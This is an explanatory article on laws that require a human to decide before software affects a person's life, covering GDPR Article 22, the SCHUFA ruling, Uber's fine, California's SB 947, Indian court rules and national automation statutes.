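# Bans on fully automated AI decisions about people's lives, and the case for requiring a human in the loop

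## What does a ban on end-to-end automation forbid?

A ban on end-to-end automation prohibits an organisation from letting software both make a decision about a person and put it into effect without anyone judging the individual case. An agency or company can still use software to gather records, score applications and recommend an answer, provided that a person decides before the answer takes effect. France adopted such a rule in 1978, and the European Union followed in 1995. In 2026, legislators in California and officials in the Indian state of Karnataka took up the same idea for AI.

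Suppose a woman who works part time claims housing benefit online. The agency's software checks her identity against the population register and fetches her earnings from the tax authority. The income limit is 1,500 a month. She normally earns 900, but last month her employer paid three months' wages at once, so the record shows 2,700. The software assesses her as over the limit, refuses the claim, enters the refusal in her file and sends her a letter. This takes a few minutes, and nobody at the agency looks at her claim.

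A ban would require a human decision at one step in this process, between the assessment and the refusal. The software could still receive the form, fetch the records and do the arithmetic, but it could not refuse the claim as "over the limit" until a caseworker had looked at it and decided it. A clerk who scans paper forms at the start or posts the letters at the end would not satisfy the rule, because neither judges whether the woman qualifies. An appeal officer does judge that, but only after the refusal has taken effect, when the rent may already have gone unpaid. Only some laws accept this after-the-fact review as a substitute for a decision by a person.

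### In, on and over the loop

In writing on automation, the "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. For example, if a system finds that a woman's income is too high for a benefit, a caseworker has to open her file and confirm the refusal before it becomes final, and her claim waits if the caseworker is on holiday.

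A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can intervene. The software sends out refusals as it produces them, while a supervisor follows them on a screen, perhaps with an alert for odd cases. A supervisor who notices the jump from 900 to 2,700 can stop the refusal letter, but it will go out if the supervisor is looking at another claim.

Humans over the loop set the rules and review overall results, but they don't review individual cases. They choose the income limit and the databases, and they study the totals each quarter. They may be better placed than any caseworker to discover that the software misreads back pay, because their figures would show a cluster of refusals among people whose employers paid late. However, they would discover this weeks after the woman received her letter.

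If the person overseeing a decision does nothing, the decision takes effect when they are on the loop but not when they are in it. An organisation can easily blur this difference. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US National Labor Relations Board in a letter that the company's system generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". A spokesperson later denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone, and the company maintained that supervisors could override the process. *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog essay by SmarterArticles, retells the exchange and treats the power to override as its most important detail. The lawyer's statement is compatible with the claim that supervisors could override the process. Together they describe supervisors on the loop, because a dismissal goes ahead unless a supervisor intervenes.

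Read strictly, a ban on end-to-end automation requires a human in the loop, because a supervisor who could have stopped the woman's refusal but did not look at it has not judged her case. Even this stricter position guarantees little by itself, since a caseworker who has twenty seconds for each file and cannot see the payslips will probably confirm nearly everything. Approving a system's output without examining the case is called rubber-stamping, and drafters who want to exclude it usually describe the required human involvement with a word such as "meaningful".

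### Banning a use and banning a configuration

Rules that restrict AI in decisions about people take two forms, which public debate often confuses. A ban on a use forbids AI for some purpose altogether. A ban on a configuration allows AI for that purpose, but only if a person is also involved. A rule is the second kind if adding a careful and competent person to the process would make the process lawful. That is true of the housing claim, so a rule against refusing benefits by software alone is a ban on a configuration.

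On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that bans a configuration and another that bans a use. The first, which Kobie (2026) reported in *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, forbids employers to discipline or fire workers by software without human oversight. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The second bans workplace surveillance tools that infer employees' emotional states or collect their neural data. Using a tool to infer employees' moods would break this law even if a manager carefully reviewed every result.

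SmarterArticles objects that the dismissal law leaves the scoring, ranking and monitoring systems running, and that the human reviewer checks the machine using the machine's own numbers. The first point is true of every ban on a configuration, and whether it is a defect depends on what one objects to. Requiring a manager to sign off on a dismissal does little for a worker who objects to the pace a warehouse system sets or to being measured by the minute, but it may do a good deal for one who complains that nobody asked why her rate fell that week, if the manager does ask. The second point is about whether the reviewer has any independent information on which to base a decision, and choosing between the two kinds of ban cannot settle that.

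Karnataka's plans put the two kinds in a single list. In March 2026 the state government convened a 13-member committee, led by Infosys co-founder Kris Gopalakrishnan, to draft a policy for AI in government and public services. According to the Deccan Herald, members at the first meeting discussed restricting the social scoring of citizens, surveillance that is illegal or excessive for its purpose, profiling that discriminates against or excludes people, and "high-stakes automated decision-making without meaningful human oversight". The last item passes the test above, but social scoring fails it, because having an official approve each citizen's score by hand would not fix the problem. Rediff's *Karnataka Establishes Committee to Guide Ethical AI Use in Government* (2026) lists the same practices as ones to be "prohibited or restricted", which leaves unclear how strict each rule would be.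 The committee had 90 days to make its final recommendations, and these were topics for it to discuss, not rules binding on departments.

European and Californian legislators used the word "solely" in their rules, while Karnataka's committee referred to missing oversight. "End-to-end automation" describes what these wordings have in common. India's national AI guidelines are looser than any of them. The government's Press Information Bureau presents the guidelines as a framework of principles. The relevant principle, that people should keep meaningful control wherever possible, forbids nothing outright.

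Some rules that look like bans on a use of AI are bans on a configuration. In June 2026, a committee of India's Supreme Court published draft regulations that include a complete ban on using AI to decide judicial outcomes, The Wire (2026) reported. The same draft lets AI systems assist a court, subservient to human judgment. The ban is strict, but it would therefore allow a judge to read an AI summary and then rule.

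### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The French rule grew out of a scandal over government files. In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a plan, called SAFARI, to link the state's records on each person through a single identification number. The government set up a commission on computing and liberty, whose work led to the Data Protection Act of 6 January 1978.

Article 2 of that act contained both kinds of ban, and covered decisions that involved an assessment of human behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on automated processing that gave a profile of the person or their personality. Administrative bodies and private organisations could not use such processing as the *sole* basis for a decision, so a civil servant or a bank manager could still use a computer profile along with something else. Article 3 gave people the right to know and dispute the information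 and reasoning behind automated processing when an organisation held the results against them.

The word "sole" then entered European law through a measure that was partly about trade. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) explain in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that by 1990 the European Commission worried that member states' differing rules on personal data would obstruct the single market. It proposed a common directive that year, which became law in 1995 as the Data Protection Directive. Article 15 required member states to grant every person the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects for them or significantly affected them, if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects". The directive's examples were performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct.

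That last condition narrowed the right. It would have covered a program that scored the housing claimant for her likelihood of fraud, but arguably not one that only compared her income with a limit, because that comparison does not evaluate any trait of hers. The directive also let an organisation automate a decision about a contract if the decision granted the person's request, but a refusal required safeguards, such as a chance for the person to put their point of view.

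Few companies took the directive seriously. Hoofnagle and colleagues blame the small fines, citing the French regulator, whose maximum penalty against Facebook in 2017 was 150,000 euros. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and enforceable since 25 May 2018, changed this. It applies in every member state without a national law to implement it. An organisation that infringes Article 22, which replaced Article 15, can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Hoofnagle and colleagues count a "clear policy preference for human-in-the-loop systems" among the regulation's main strategic implications, but the text of Article 22 only partly supports this.

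### Article 22, clause by clause

The first paragraph gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." that produces legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health or behaviour. The word "including" makes profiling just one example of what the article covers, so the article also covers the income calculation that the directive might have missed.

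The word "right" could be read in two ways. Article 22 might only let people object to an automated decision, in which case the agency's refusal would stand until the woman complained, and she could hardly complain without knowing that software had refused her. Or it might be a prohibition that applies to the agency whether or not she objects. The EU's data protection authorities took it as a prohibition in guidelines they finalised in 2018, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has since agreed, so it makes sense to call Article 22 a ban.

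The scope of Article 22 depends mostly on the word "solely". If a person takes a real part in the decision, the article does not apply, however much the software contributed, and only the GDPR's general rules on personal data remain. An agency therefore has an incentive to place a person between the assessment and the refusal and give them as little to do as possible. Under the authorities' guidelines, however, a token gesture does not count, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Article 22 can also apply to a step before the final refusal. In a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, summarised by the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, the Court of Justice treated the agency's score as an automated decision in its own right, although a bank turned the applicant down.

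A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status. One example in the guidelines is the grant or denial of a benefit that the law provides, such as housing benefit, so the woman's case clearly qualifies. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, mention the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The phrase illustrates Hoofnagle and colleagues' warning that the regulation is vague in places and that its recitals are even vaguer.

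Paragraph 2 lifts the ban when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards, or when the person gives explicit consent. The directive did not have the consent exception.

How much these exceptions weaken the ban depends on how strictly one reads them. The contract exception requires automation to be necessary, not just convenient, and under the guidelines an organisation can't rely on it if an effective and less intrusive method is available. But according to the same guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one post might need software to sift out the irrelevant ones, which suggests that volume alone can make automation necessary. On consent, Hoofnagle and colleagues stress that "take it or leave it" consent carries little weight under the GDPR,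 and they compare the standard with consent to medical treatment. A lender that offers no alternative to an automated decision would struggle to meet that standard.

Paragraph 3 requires an organisation that relies on the contract exception or on consent to provide safeguards, which must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A recital adds an explanation of the decision to this list, but recitals, unlike articles, are not binding, and lawyers continue to argue over whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation. Paragraph 4 restricts the exceptions further for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. An organisation may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest based in law, and must provide suitable safeguards in both cases.

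A bank that can show that full automation is necessary may let software refuse a loan without human involvement. For that bank, the safeguards replace the ban with human review after the decision, and only if the applicant asks for it.

The housing claimant has no contract with the agency, and her consent would count for little because a recital warns against relying on consent where a public authority holds the power. The remaining exception is authorisation by law, which allows a parliament to pass a statute letting the agency refuse claims by software alone. The minimum safeguards of paragraph 3 do not apply in that case, and the article requires only that the statute contain "suitable measures". A recital does list human intervention among the safeguards that should apply in any case, but whether she can insist on it will depend largely on what her legislature wrote.

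## When is a decision end to end, and when does it directly affect a life?

Most organisations that use software to make decisions about people also have a person involved in the process, so anyone who enforces a ban on end-to-end automation has to settle how much that person must do before the decision counts as human. They also have to settle how important a decision must be for the ban to cover it, because software makes many minor choices about people, such as which advertisement to show them, and nobody proposes that a person review those.

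### When a score is already the decision

The leading European authority on how much of a decision a human must make is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) better known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA scores people by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave alike. When OQ asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

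The Court rejected the view that SCHUFA's software had decided nothing. It read "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly enough to include a calculated score, and all sides accepted that the scoring was automated profiling. On the score's effects, the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Because the score played a "determining role" in lending, the Court treated it as an automated decision in its own right, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies. The German court still had to determine whether German law provided an exception.

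The Court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not owe OQ any explanation of the logic behind her score. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because banks generally do not have that information. Two organisations could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because staff nearly always followed the score. That is a fair inference, although the judgment relies on the pattern of refusals and does not examine what staff did with each file. An outsider can measure a pattern of outcomes, but cannot tell from it whether staff reviewed the files carefully or rubber-stamped the scores. Suppose software assesses 1,000 housing claims and gets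 20 of them wrong. A caseworker who studies every file and corrects those 20 has followed the software 98% of the time, and so has a colleague who reads nothing and changes 20 answers at random. If the test is whether staff follow the software in "almost all cases", it treats both caseworkers as equally dependent on the software.

It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The Court stressed that three parties were involved: the applicant, the agency and the bank. A housing agency that calculates its own scores already holds the information a claimant would ask for, so one half of the argument about the gap does not apply. The other half, that an organisation could escape the rule by calling the automated step "preparatory", applies equally when the score goes to a caseworker in the same organisation. A court could reasonably extend the ruling to that situation,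 but the ruling does not require it.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over decisions that it found were made without any human involvement. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate a fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Drivers with low customer ratings also lost their accounts temporarily, or permanently if their ratings stayed low.

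The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that worked on the case with the Dutch one, classes Uber's decisions to block drivers' accounts as automated because of a "complete absence of human intervention". The decisions affected drivers significantly because they cannot carry passengers or earn while their accounts are blocked. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

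Uber disputes the facts as well as the amount of the fine. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported Uber's position that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person reviewed such cases before any permanent removal, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Even if Uber is right about permanent removals, the temporary suspensions are still at issue. A driver whose account the software blocks on a Friday loses the weekend's fares if nobody reviews the case until Monday, and can dispute the suspension only after it has taken effect. The regulator's position therefore implies that a short interruption of income can be significant enough for Article 22.

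The company also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for removal, and excludes everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. The authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover, which was about 44.5 billion euros in 2025. PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital marketing, calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of that turnover. The legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The appeal may depend as much on evidence of who reviewed which account as on the meaning of "solely".

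### What California expects of the human

The Uber decision covers the case where no human reviewed the outcome, while California's privacy regulator has tried to define what a human reviewer must do. Businesses must comply with its rules on automated decision-making technology from 1 January 2027, Mondaq reports. A business that automates a major decision about someone must notify that person and give them a choice, but the rules do not ban anything outright. The definition of human involvement determines when these duties apply.

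Under the definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a business makes a decision without human involvement unless the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the system's output, reviews and analyses it and any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. This test would distinguish between the two caseworkers who each followed the software 98% of the time, because only one of them analysed anything. It is harder to enforce, however, because records will show how often a reviewer agreed with the system but not necessarily whether she thought about its output. The definition also sets no minimum time for a review.

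The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) would also have covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, including many tools that only advise. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces the human. Littler, an employment law firm, therefore suggests that employers consider adding adequate human review, which takes a process outside the rules. The GDPR creates a similar incentive, as the previous section explained. In both systems, how much this review helps the people affected depends on how strictly regulators check the reviewer's work.

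### "Solely" and "primarily" in SB 947

SB 947, the California law on dismissals that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, sets different rules depending on how much an employer relies on software (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. An employer that relies on the output, but not primarily, has no duty to corroborate it.

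The law doesn't define "solely" or "primarily". "Solely" is fairly clear at the extreme, where software issues the dismissal and nobody intervenes. "Primarily" is much harder. Suppose a warehouse system ranks a packer in the bottom 2% and recommends dismissal, and her manager also knows that she has been late twice. If he would have kept her without the ranking, the employer relied on it primarily under any sensible reading. If he had been preparing to dismiss her for lateness for months, perhaps it did not. Many cases will fall between these, and the employer has an incentive to say that the ranking hardly mattered. The law partly deals with this through the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

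The duty to corroborate is also looser than it sounds, because the reviewer may use the data that went into the system's output instead of supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The law therefore lets the reviewer check the machine with the machine's own numbers, as SmarterArticles complains. A manager who rereads the scan counts behind the packer's ranking has arguably corroborated it, although he could not learn from the counts that her scanner was faulty.

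SB 947 might not protect Uber's drivers. Legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions protected a "worker" against "deactivation", the platforms' word for closing an account, while the final version protects an "employee" against discipline and termination. It probably doesn't cover drivers whom the law treats as independent contractors. The penalties are also far smaller. At $500 per violation, 126 unlawful dismissals would cost an employer $63,000 if each counted as one violation, although a court could add punitive damages and legal fees.

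### Two readings of "human life"

In a ban on automating decisions that "directly affect human life", "life" could mean being alive, so the ban would cover decisions that may kill or injure someone. It could also mean the life a person leads, which an organisation may make worse without physically harming them, by stopping their income, detaining them or refusing them treatment.

The narrow reading covers the dose from a drug pump, the order in which ambulances go out, the steering of a driverless car and the release of a weapon. It excludes every dispute described so far: the loan OQ wanted, the Uber drivers' accounts, the packer's job and the housing claim. It also excludes most of what European legislators have had in mind since 1978. It appeals because hardly anyone disputes the stakes in the cases it covers, and because it leaves the routine business of banks and benefit offices alone.

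Existing laws mostly follow the wide reading. Article 22 covers any legal or similarly significant effect. California's privacy rules cover lending, education, healthcare, and work as an employee or independent contractor, according to Kegler Brown, another law firm. They also cover housing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), a staff analysis of the California bill on dismissals, uses the phrase "life-impacting decisions" plainly in the wide sense. The wide reading also includes liberty, but these laws do little to protect it, because California's privacy rules apply to businesses and the EU regulates police use of personal data largely through a separate directive.

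Even a wide reading needs a limit, which is hard to set. PPC Land notes that choosing which advertisement a person sees generally doesn't have a significant effect, whereas the Dutch authority decided that suspending a driver did. Shift rotas lie in between, because an employee whom the software leaves off for one day loses a day's pay, but one left off for a month is in effect out of a job. California's list makes it easier for a business to know in advance whether a rule applies, while the EU's open standard can cover harms that nobody thought to list. Legislators who set a low threshold also risk a veto. Newsom vetoed the predecessor of SB 947 in 2025, complaining, as HR Dive reported, that it required notification for "even the most innocuous tools".

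The scope of a ban also depends on the word "directly". If an agency wrongly stops a sick man's benefit, he turns off the heating, and a month later he is in hospital with pneumonia, the decision has arguably affected a human life. Counting such cases would make the narrow reading cover most of what the wide one does, because poverty and lost treatment do injure people. A drafter who wants the narrow version must therefore require that no further decision or event come between the software and the injury. The same requirement would undermine the wide version by excluding credit scores, which affect applicants only through a bank. The CJEU refused to exempt SCHUFA on that ground.

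### Formulas, rankings and chains of agents

The income limit in the housing claim involves no machine learning, but Article 22 still covers it. California's privacy rules are similar. The California Privacy Protection Agency told a commenter that they apply to any computation that replaces human decision-making, and the National Law Review notes that even a spreadsheet can qualify. Under both tests, a fixed formula that refuses people without human involvement is end to end.

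SB 947, by contrast, covers only processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that are used to assist or replace "human discretionary decisionmaking", and it expressly excludes calculators and databases. A payroll program that counts missed shifts and sends a dismissal letter after the third is probably exempt, unless counting absences is "data analytics", which the law doesn't define. Employers may therefore be free to automate dismissals end to end if the rule is simple enough.

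Even when a formula decides a claim, a person may still need to judge the facts. A caseworker can't waive the income limit, but she could have noticed that the figure of 2,700 in the housing claim, though an accurate record of last month's payment, was misleading as a measure of the woman's monthly income. The argument for exempting formulas because they leave a person nothing to judge is much stronger for a pension that starts on a certain birthday, where the facts are as fixed as the rule. Both decisions are end to end under the tests, and EU law leaves it to the legislature to decide whether to authorise the pension calculation.

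A ranking can deny somebody a service without anyone refusing them. Imagine a specialist clinic that receives 300 referrals a month and has 40 appointments. Software sorts the referrals by urgency, and a doctor sees patients from the top of the list, judging each of the 40 cases carefully. The patient in place 280 never hears from the clinic because more urgent referrals keep arriving. The clinic could truthfully say that it has not turned him away and that a doctor makes every clinical decision.

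The reasoning in SCHUFA probably defeats that defence. A "decision" includes an act that significantly affects someone, and his place on the list determined that he would not be seen. His case also had no human involvement under California's test, because the doctor worked only on other people's cases and nobody reviewed the output about him. That test applies, however, only if never reaching a patient counts as a denial of healthcare. Both tests are harder to apply further up the list, because neither defines when a delay becomes a significant effect. The patient in place 41 may wait only another week, and how long anyone waits depends on the clinic's capacity that month as well as on the software.

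Requiring a person to examine all 300 referrals would remove the doubt, but it would also remove much of the reason for having the list. Littler likewise says the human involvement California requires may be impractical when AI ranks thousands of applicants for a few positions.

Chains of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, present the opposite difficulty because a human is involved. Suppose one agent collects a claimant's bank records, another judges whether her explanation of a payment is credible, a third calculates what she owes, and a fourth drafts a penalty notice. An official then reads a one-page summary and signs. Formally, the official is in the loop, because nothing takes effect without the signature.

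Under California's test, the answer would depend on what else the official examined. If he reads "explanation not credible" in the summary but never sees the explanation, he has not analysed the other relevant information, and the decision is automated despite his signature. The decision could also be automated under SCHUFA, because the credibility finding may itself be the decision if everything after it follows almost automatically. This argument is strongest when a different company supplies the agent, because SCHUFA also involved three parties. It is less certain when one agency runs the whole process.

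SB 947's method would work worst here. If an employer used such a chain of agents to investigate misconduct, the reviewer could corroborate the last agent's conclusion with the data behind it, but an earlier agent may have written that data, for instance as a summary of an interview. The reviewer would then be checking one output of the system against another. All of these tests require evidence about what the signer could see and how often he declined to sign, and the organisation chart alone doesn't provide it.

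### Approvals, brakes and defibrillators

A legislature has to choose whether its ban covers all automated decisions or only adverse ones. Few people would have objected if the housing software had approved the woman's claim within minutes, but Article 22 doesn't distinguish between favorable and unfavorable decisions, and an approval would change her legal position as much as a refusal. California's privacy rules likewise cover the "provision or denial" of services, as quoted by the payments news site PYMNTS. SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, so an automatic approval would fall outside it.

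A ban limited to adverse decisions would need to cover some approvals too, because an approval can contain a refusal. An agency that grants 600 a month to someone entitled to 800 has refused her 200, and a bank may approve a loan at a very high interest rate. When a landlord's software approves one applicant for a flat, it turns down all the others. Even if the ban covered these cases, software could still approve the easy claims and pass the rest to caseworkers, who would know that the software had not approved them. That may affect how the caseworkers read those claims.

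A ban that strictly requires a human in the loop can't simply adopt the narrow reading of "human life", because a literal reading of the ban would forbid automatic emergency braking, which exists to prevent deaths. The system detects an obstacle, predicts an imminent collision and applies the brakes. No person judges the individual case, and somebody may live or die by the result, so the decision is end to end and directly affects a life. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 14 metres every second, so it would hit a pedestrian while the system waited for a person's approval.

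Current laws on automated decisions mostly avoid this result, though for reasons unrelated to the stakes. Article 22 protects people whose personal data an organisation processes to reach a decision about them, and a braking system measures distance and speed but doesn't need to identify who is in the road. Stopping a car also doesn't provide or deny a service on California's list. A legislature that based a new ban on the risk of death or injury would lose these accidental exemptions and have to write its own, perhaps for actions that must happen too quickly for a person to approve.

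An implanted defibrillator is a harder case because it does process data about an identifiable person. It monitors a patient's heart and delivers a shock within seconds if it detects a rhythm that could kill, by which time the patient may be unconscious. A cardiologist chose the settings and will review the recordings later, which puts a human over the loop, but nobody approves the shock. The device directly affects a human life on either reading of "human life", and when it misclassifies a harmless rhythm as dangerous, the patient receives a painful, unnecessary shock.

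Article 22 of the GDPR might cover a shock from an implanted heart device. The device evaluates the patient's health automatically, the recitals say that a decision "may include a measure", and a shock is certainly significant. But the recitals' examples are online credit refusals and online recruitment, and the article's safeguards make little sense here, since a right to contest the shock is useless while the heart is failing. If the article does apply, the likeliest exception is explicit consent. A patient who agrees to the implant has thought about the risk beforehand and accepted a rule for a moment when she will be unable to choose. The text leaves open whether her signature on a surgical form also counts as explicit consent to automated decisions.

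## Which laws and proposals require a human, and how strictly?

Rules on automated decisions can be ranked by what they let software do with a housing claim when no caseworker is available. The strictest make the claim wait for a caseworker. Others let the software refuse it, but only if the law leaves officials no discretion, or only if someone has the means to stop the refusal. The most permissive let the software refuse the claim and give the claimant a right to ask for a person to review the decision afterwards.

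A rule's strictness is a poor guide to whether it is in force. India's strict rules for its courts are a national draft, while the UK's permissive rules have applied since February 2026. Over the past decade, Germany, France, Finland and the UK have all passed laws permitting full automation, each with different conditions, so the general trend has been away from prohibition. The exceptions are a few areas where legislators and judges think a machine should never make the final decision.

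### Judges, doctors and weapons

On 19 July 2025, the High Court of the Indian state of Kerala issued one of the plainest prohibitions. Its policy for the district courts, which NDTV reported, forbids judges to use AI tools to reach a finding, order or judgment, or to grant relief, "under any circumstances". The policy also binds court staff, interns and law clerks, and covers their own phones and laptops as well as the court's equipment. Anyone who breaks it may face disciplinary action.

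This is close to a ban, because even careful human review does not make the use lawful. A judge who asks a chatbot whether a witness's story is consistent, rereads the evidence and then agrees with the chatbot has arguably used it to reach a finding. Approved tools may still help with tasks such as translation if a person verifies the result. Courts must record every use, including the tool and how someone checked its output. The rule is hard to enforce because judges would have to record their own private use of a chatbot.

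The draft regulations that a committee of India's Supreme Court published in June 2026 would reach much further. They would cover every court in the country, along with tribunals and statutory commissions that decide disputes, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). Regulation 20 forbids using AI to reach judicial outcomes, including sentences and findings on whether a witness is credible. A softer passage bars courts from deciding a matter by algorithm "alone" or purely from AI-produced material, and makes the human judge the "determinative authority".

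These two passages could lead to different results in the same case. Suppose a judge deciding on bail reads a software estimate of the risk that the accused will flee, together with the police report and the lawyers' arguments. The softer passage allows this because the judge has not relied on the software alone, but Regulation 20 arguably does not if the estimate helped to produce the outcome. The draft also permits AI to prioritise a court's docket under human supervision. This ordering can determine how long a person in custody waits for a hearing, even though it decides no case, much as the clinic's ranking determined which patients a doctor saw. The committee invited comments until 20 June 2026.

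Several US states have passed binding prohibitions for health insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, meaning whether a patient needs the treatment a doctor has requested. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. In Arizona, a law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. Texas has the strictest wording. Since September 2025, it has barred automated systems from making an adverse decision on medical necessity even "partly".

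All three laws restrict only refusals, so an insurer can still let software approve a scan within seconds. They also specify more than most rules do about what the reviewer must consider. California's reviewer has to look at the treating doctor's recommendation, which comes from outside the insurer's software, so rereading the software's own data is not enough. The laws have two large gaps. They mostly don't cover refusals to pay for reasons other than medical necessity, such as a policy exclusion or an incomplete form. Federal law also exempts health plans that employers fund themselves from most state insurance regulation, so many workers get no protection from the three laws.

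For weapons, the firmest commitments concern nuclear launch, and they are political promises that no court can enforce. The United States, the UK and France stated in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. These promises still allow AI to analyse the radar and satellite data on which a president would rely. No comparable agreement covers conventional autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva under a UN arms convention agreed to start developing rules for them, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and the governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States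 had proposed a slower path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

### Automation where the official has nothing to judge

Germany, Finland and France allow public bodies to fully automate some decisions, and try to limit this to cases where a person would add nothing. All three rely on the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR that lets national law authorise automated decisions.

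Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1 January 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision specifically permits it and the decision leaves the authority neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has discretion when the law says it *may* do something, such as waive a fee. It has a margin of assessment when courts defer to its judgment in applying a standard, as they do when examiners mark an oral exam. Software can therefore issue a decision on its own only if the facts and the law allow a single answer.

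That condition is looser than it appears, because it depends on how much freedom the law gives the official, not on how much thought the case needs. German administrative law contains many vague terms, such as "undue hardship", and the courts usually treat them as having one correct meaning that judges can fully review, so an authority applying such a term formally has no margin of assessment. Section 35a would then not stop a legislature from letting software decide whether somebody faces undue hardship, even though two experienced officials might well disagree about it.

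The housing claim also falls outside section 35a, because housing benefit in Germany comes under the Social Code. Section 31a of that code allows a decision to be made entirely by software unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. It requires no separate authorising provision and does not mention discretion. But if a claimant states a fact that matters to her case and that the automated process would not have found, the authority must take it into account. Had the part-time worker written that last month's 2,700 included back pay, the agency could not lawfully have ignored it. This protection depends on her knowing that the payment would cause trouble and on the online form giving her somewhere to explain it.

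Finland reached a similar position after a dispute over its tax administration, which was issuing large numbers of automated decisions. In 2019 the deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that these decisions lacked a sufficient basis in law. Parliament then added a chapter on automation to the Administrative Procedure Act, and the chapter took effect on 1 May 2023. An authority may decide a matter automatically if no part of it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The software must follow processing rules that people have written in advance, based on the law. Private individuals must also be able to demand a free review from the authority if a decision goes against them.

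The Finnish law thus allows an authority to divide a case between a person and a program. In the housing claim, an official could record from the payslips that the 2,700 was three months' wages, and the software could then calculate the average, compare it with the limit and issue the decision. The official would handle the one question that needs judgment, and nobody would have to confirm the arithmetic. This division works only if the authority can tell in advance which claims need that judgment. A system that refers a claim to an official when income jumps by more than half would have referred hers, but one that checks only for missing documents would not have, because her record was complete.

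Requiring people to write the rules also excludes most machine learning from the final decision, since a machine-learning system derives its rules from past data. France's Constitutional Council, which can strike down legislation before it takes effect, ruled on a related law on 12 June 2018. The law relaxed the French rule of 1978 by allowing administrative decisions to be fully automated, and the Council upheld it because of its safeguards. The authority must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If it cannot explain them without revealing legally protected secrets, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis for the decision. The person can appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The law also bars the use of sensitive data in such decisions.

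The Council added its own condition that an authority must understand its algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated their case. It concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This is narrower than the ban on self-learning algorithms that people often describe. If an agency trains a model on old benefit files, then freezes, tests and approves it, the bar does not apply because the model no longer revises its rules. The agency must still explain how the model treated each case, which may be the greater obstacle for a model with millions of numerical settings. A system that kept adjusting itself as new claims arrived would fail both the bar on self-revision and the duty to explain.

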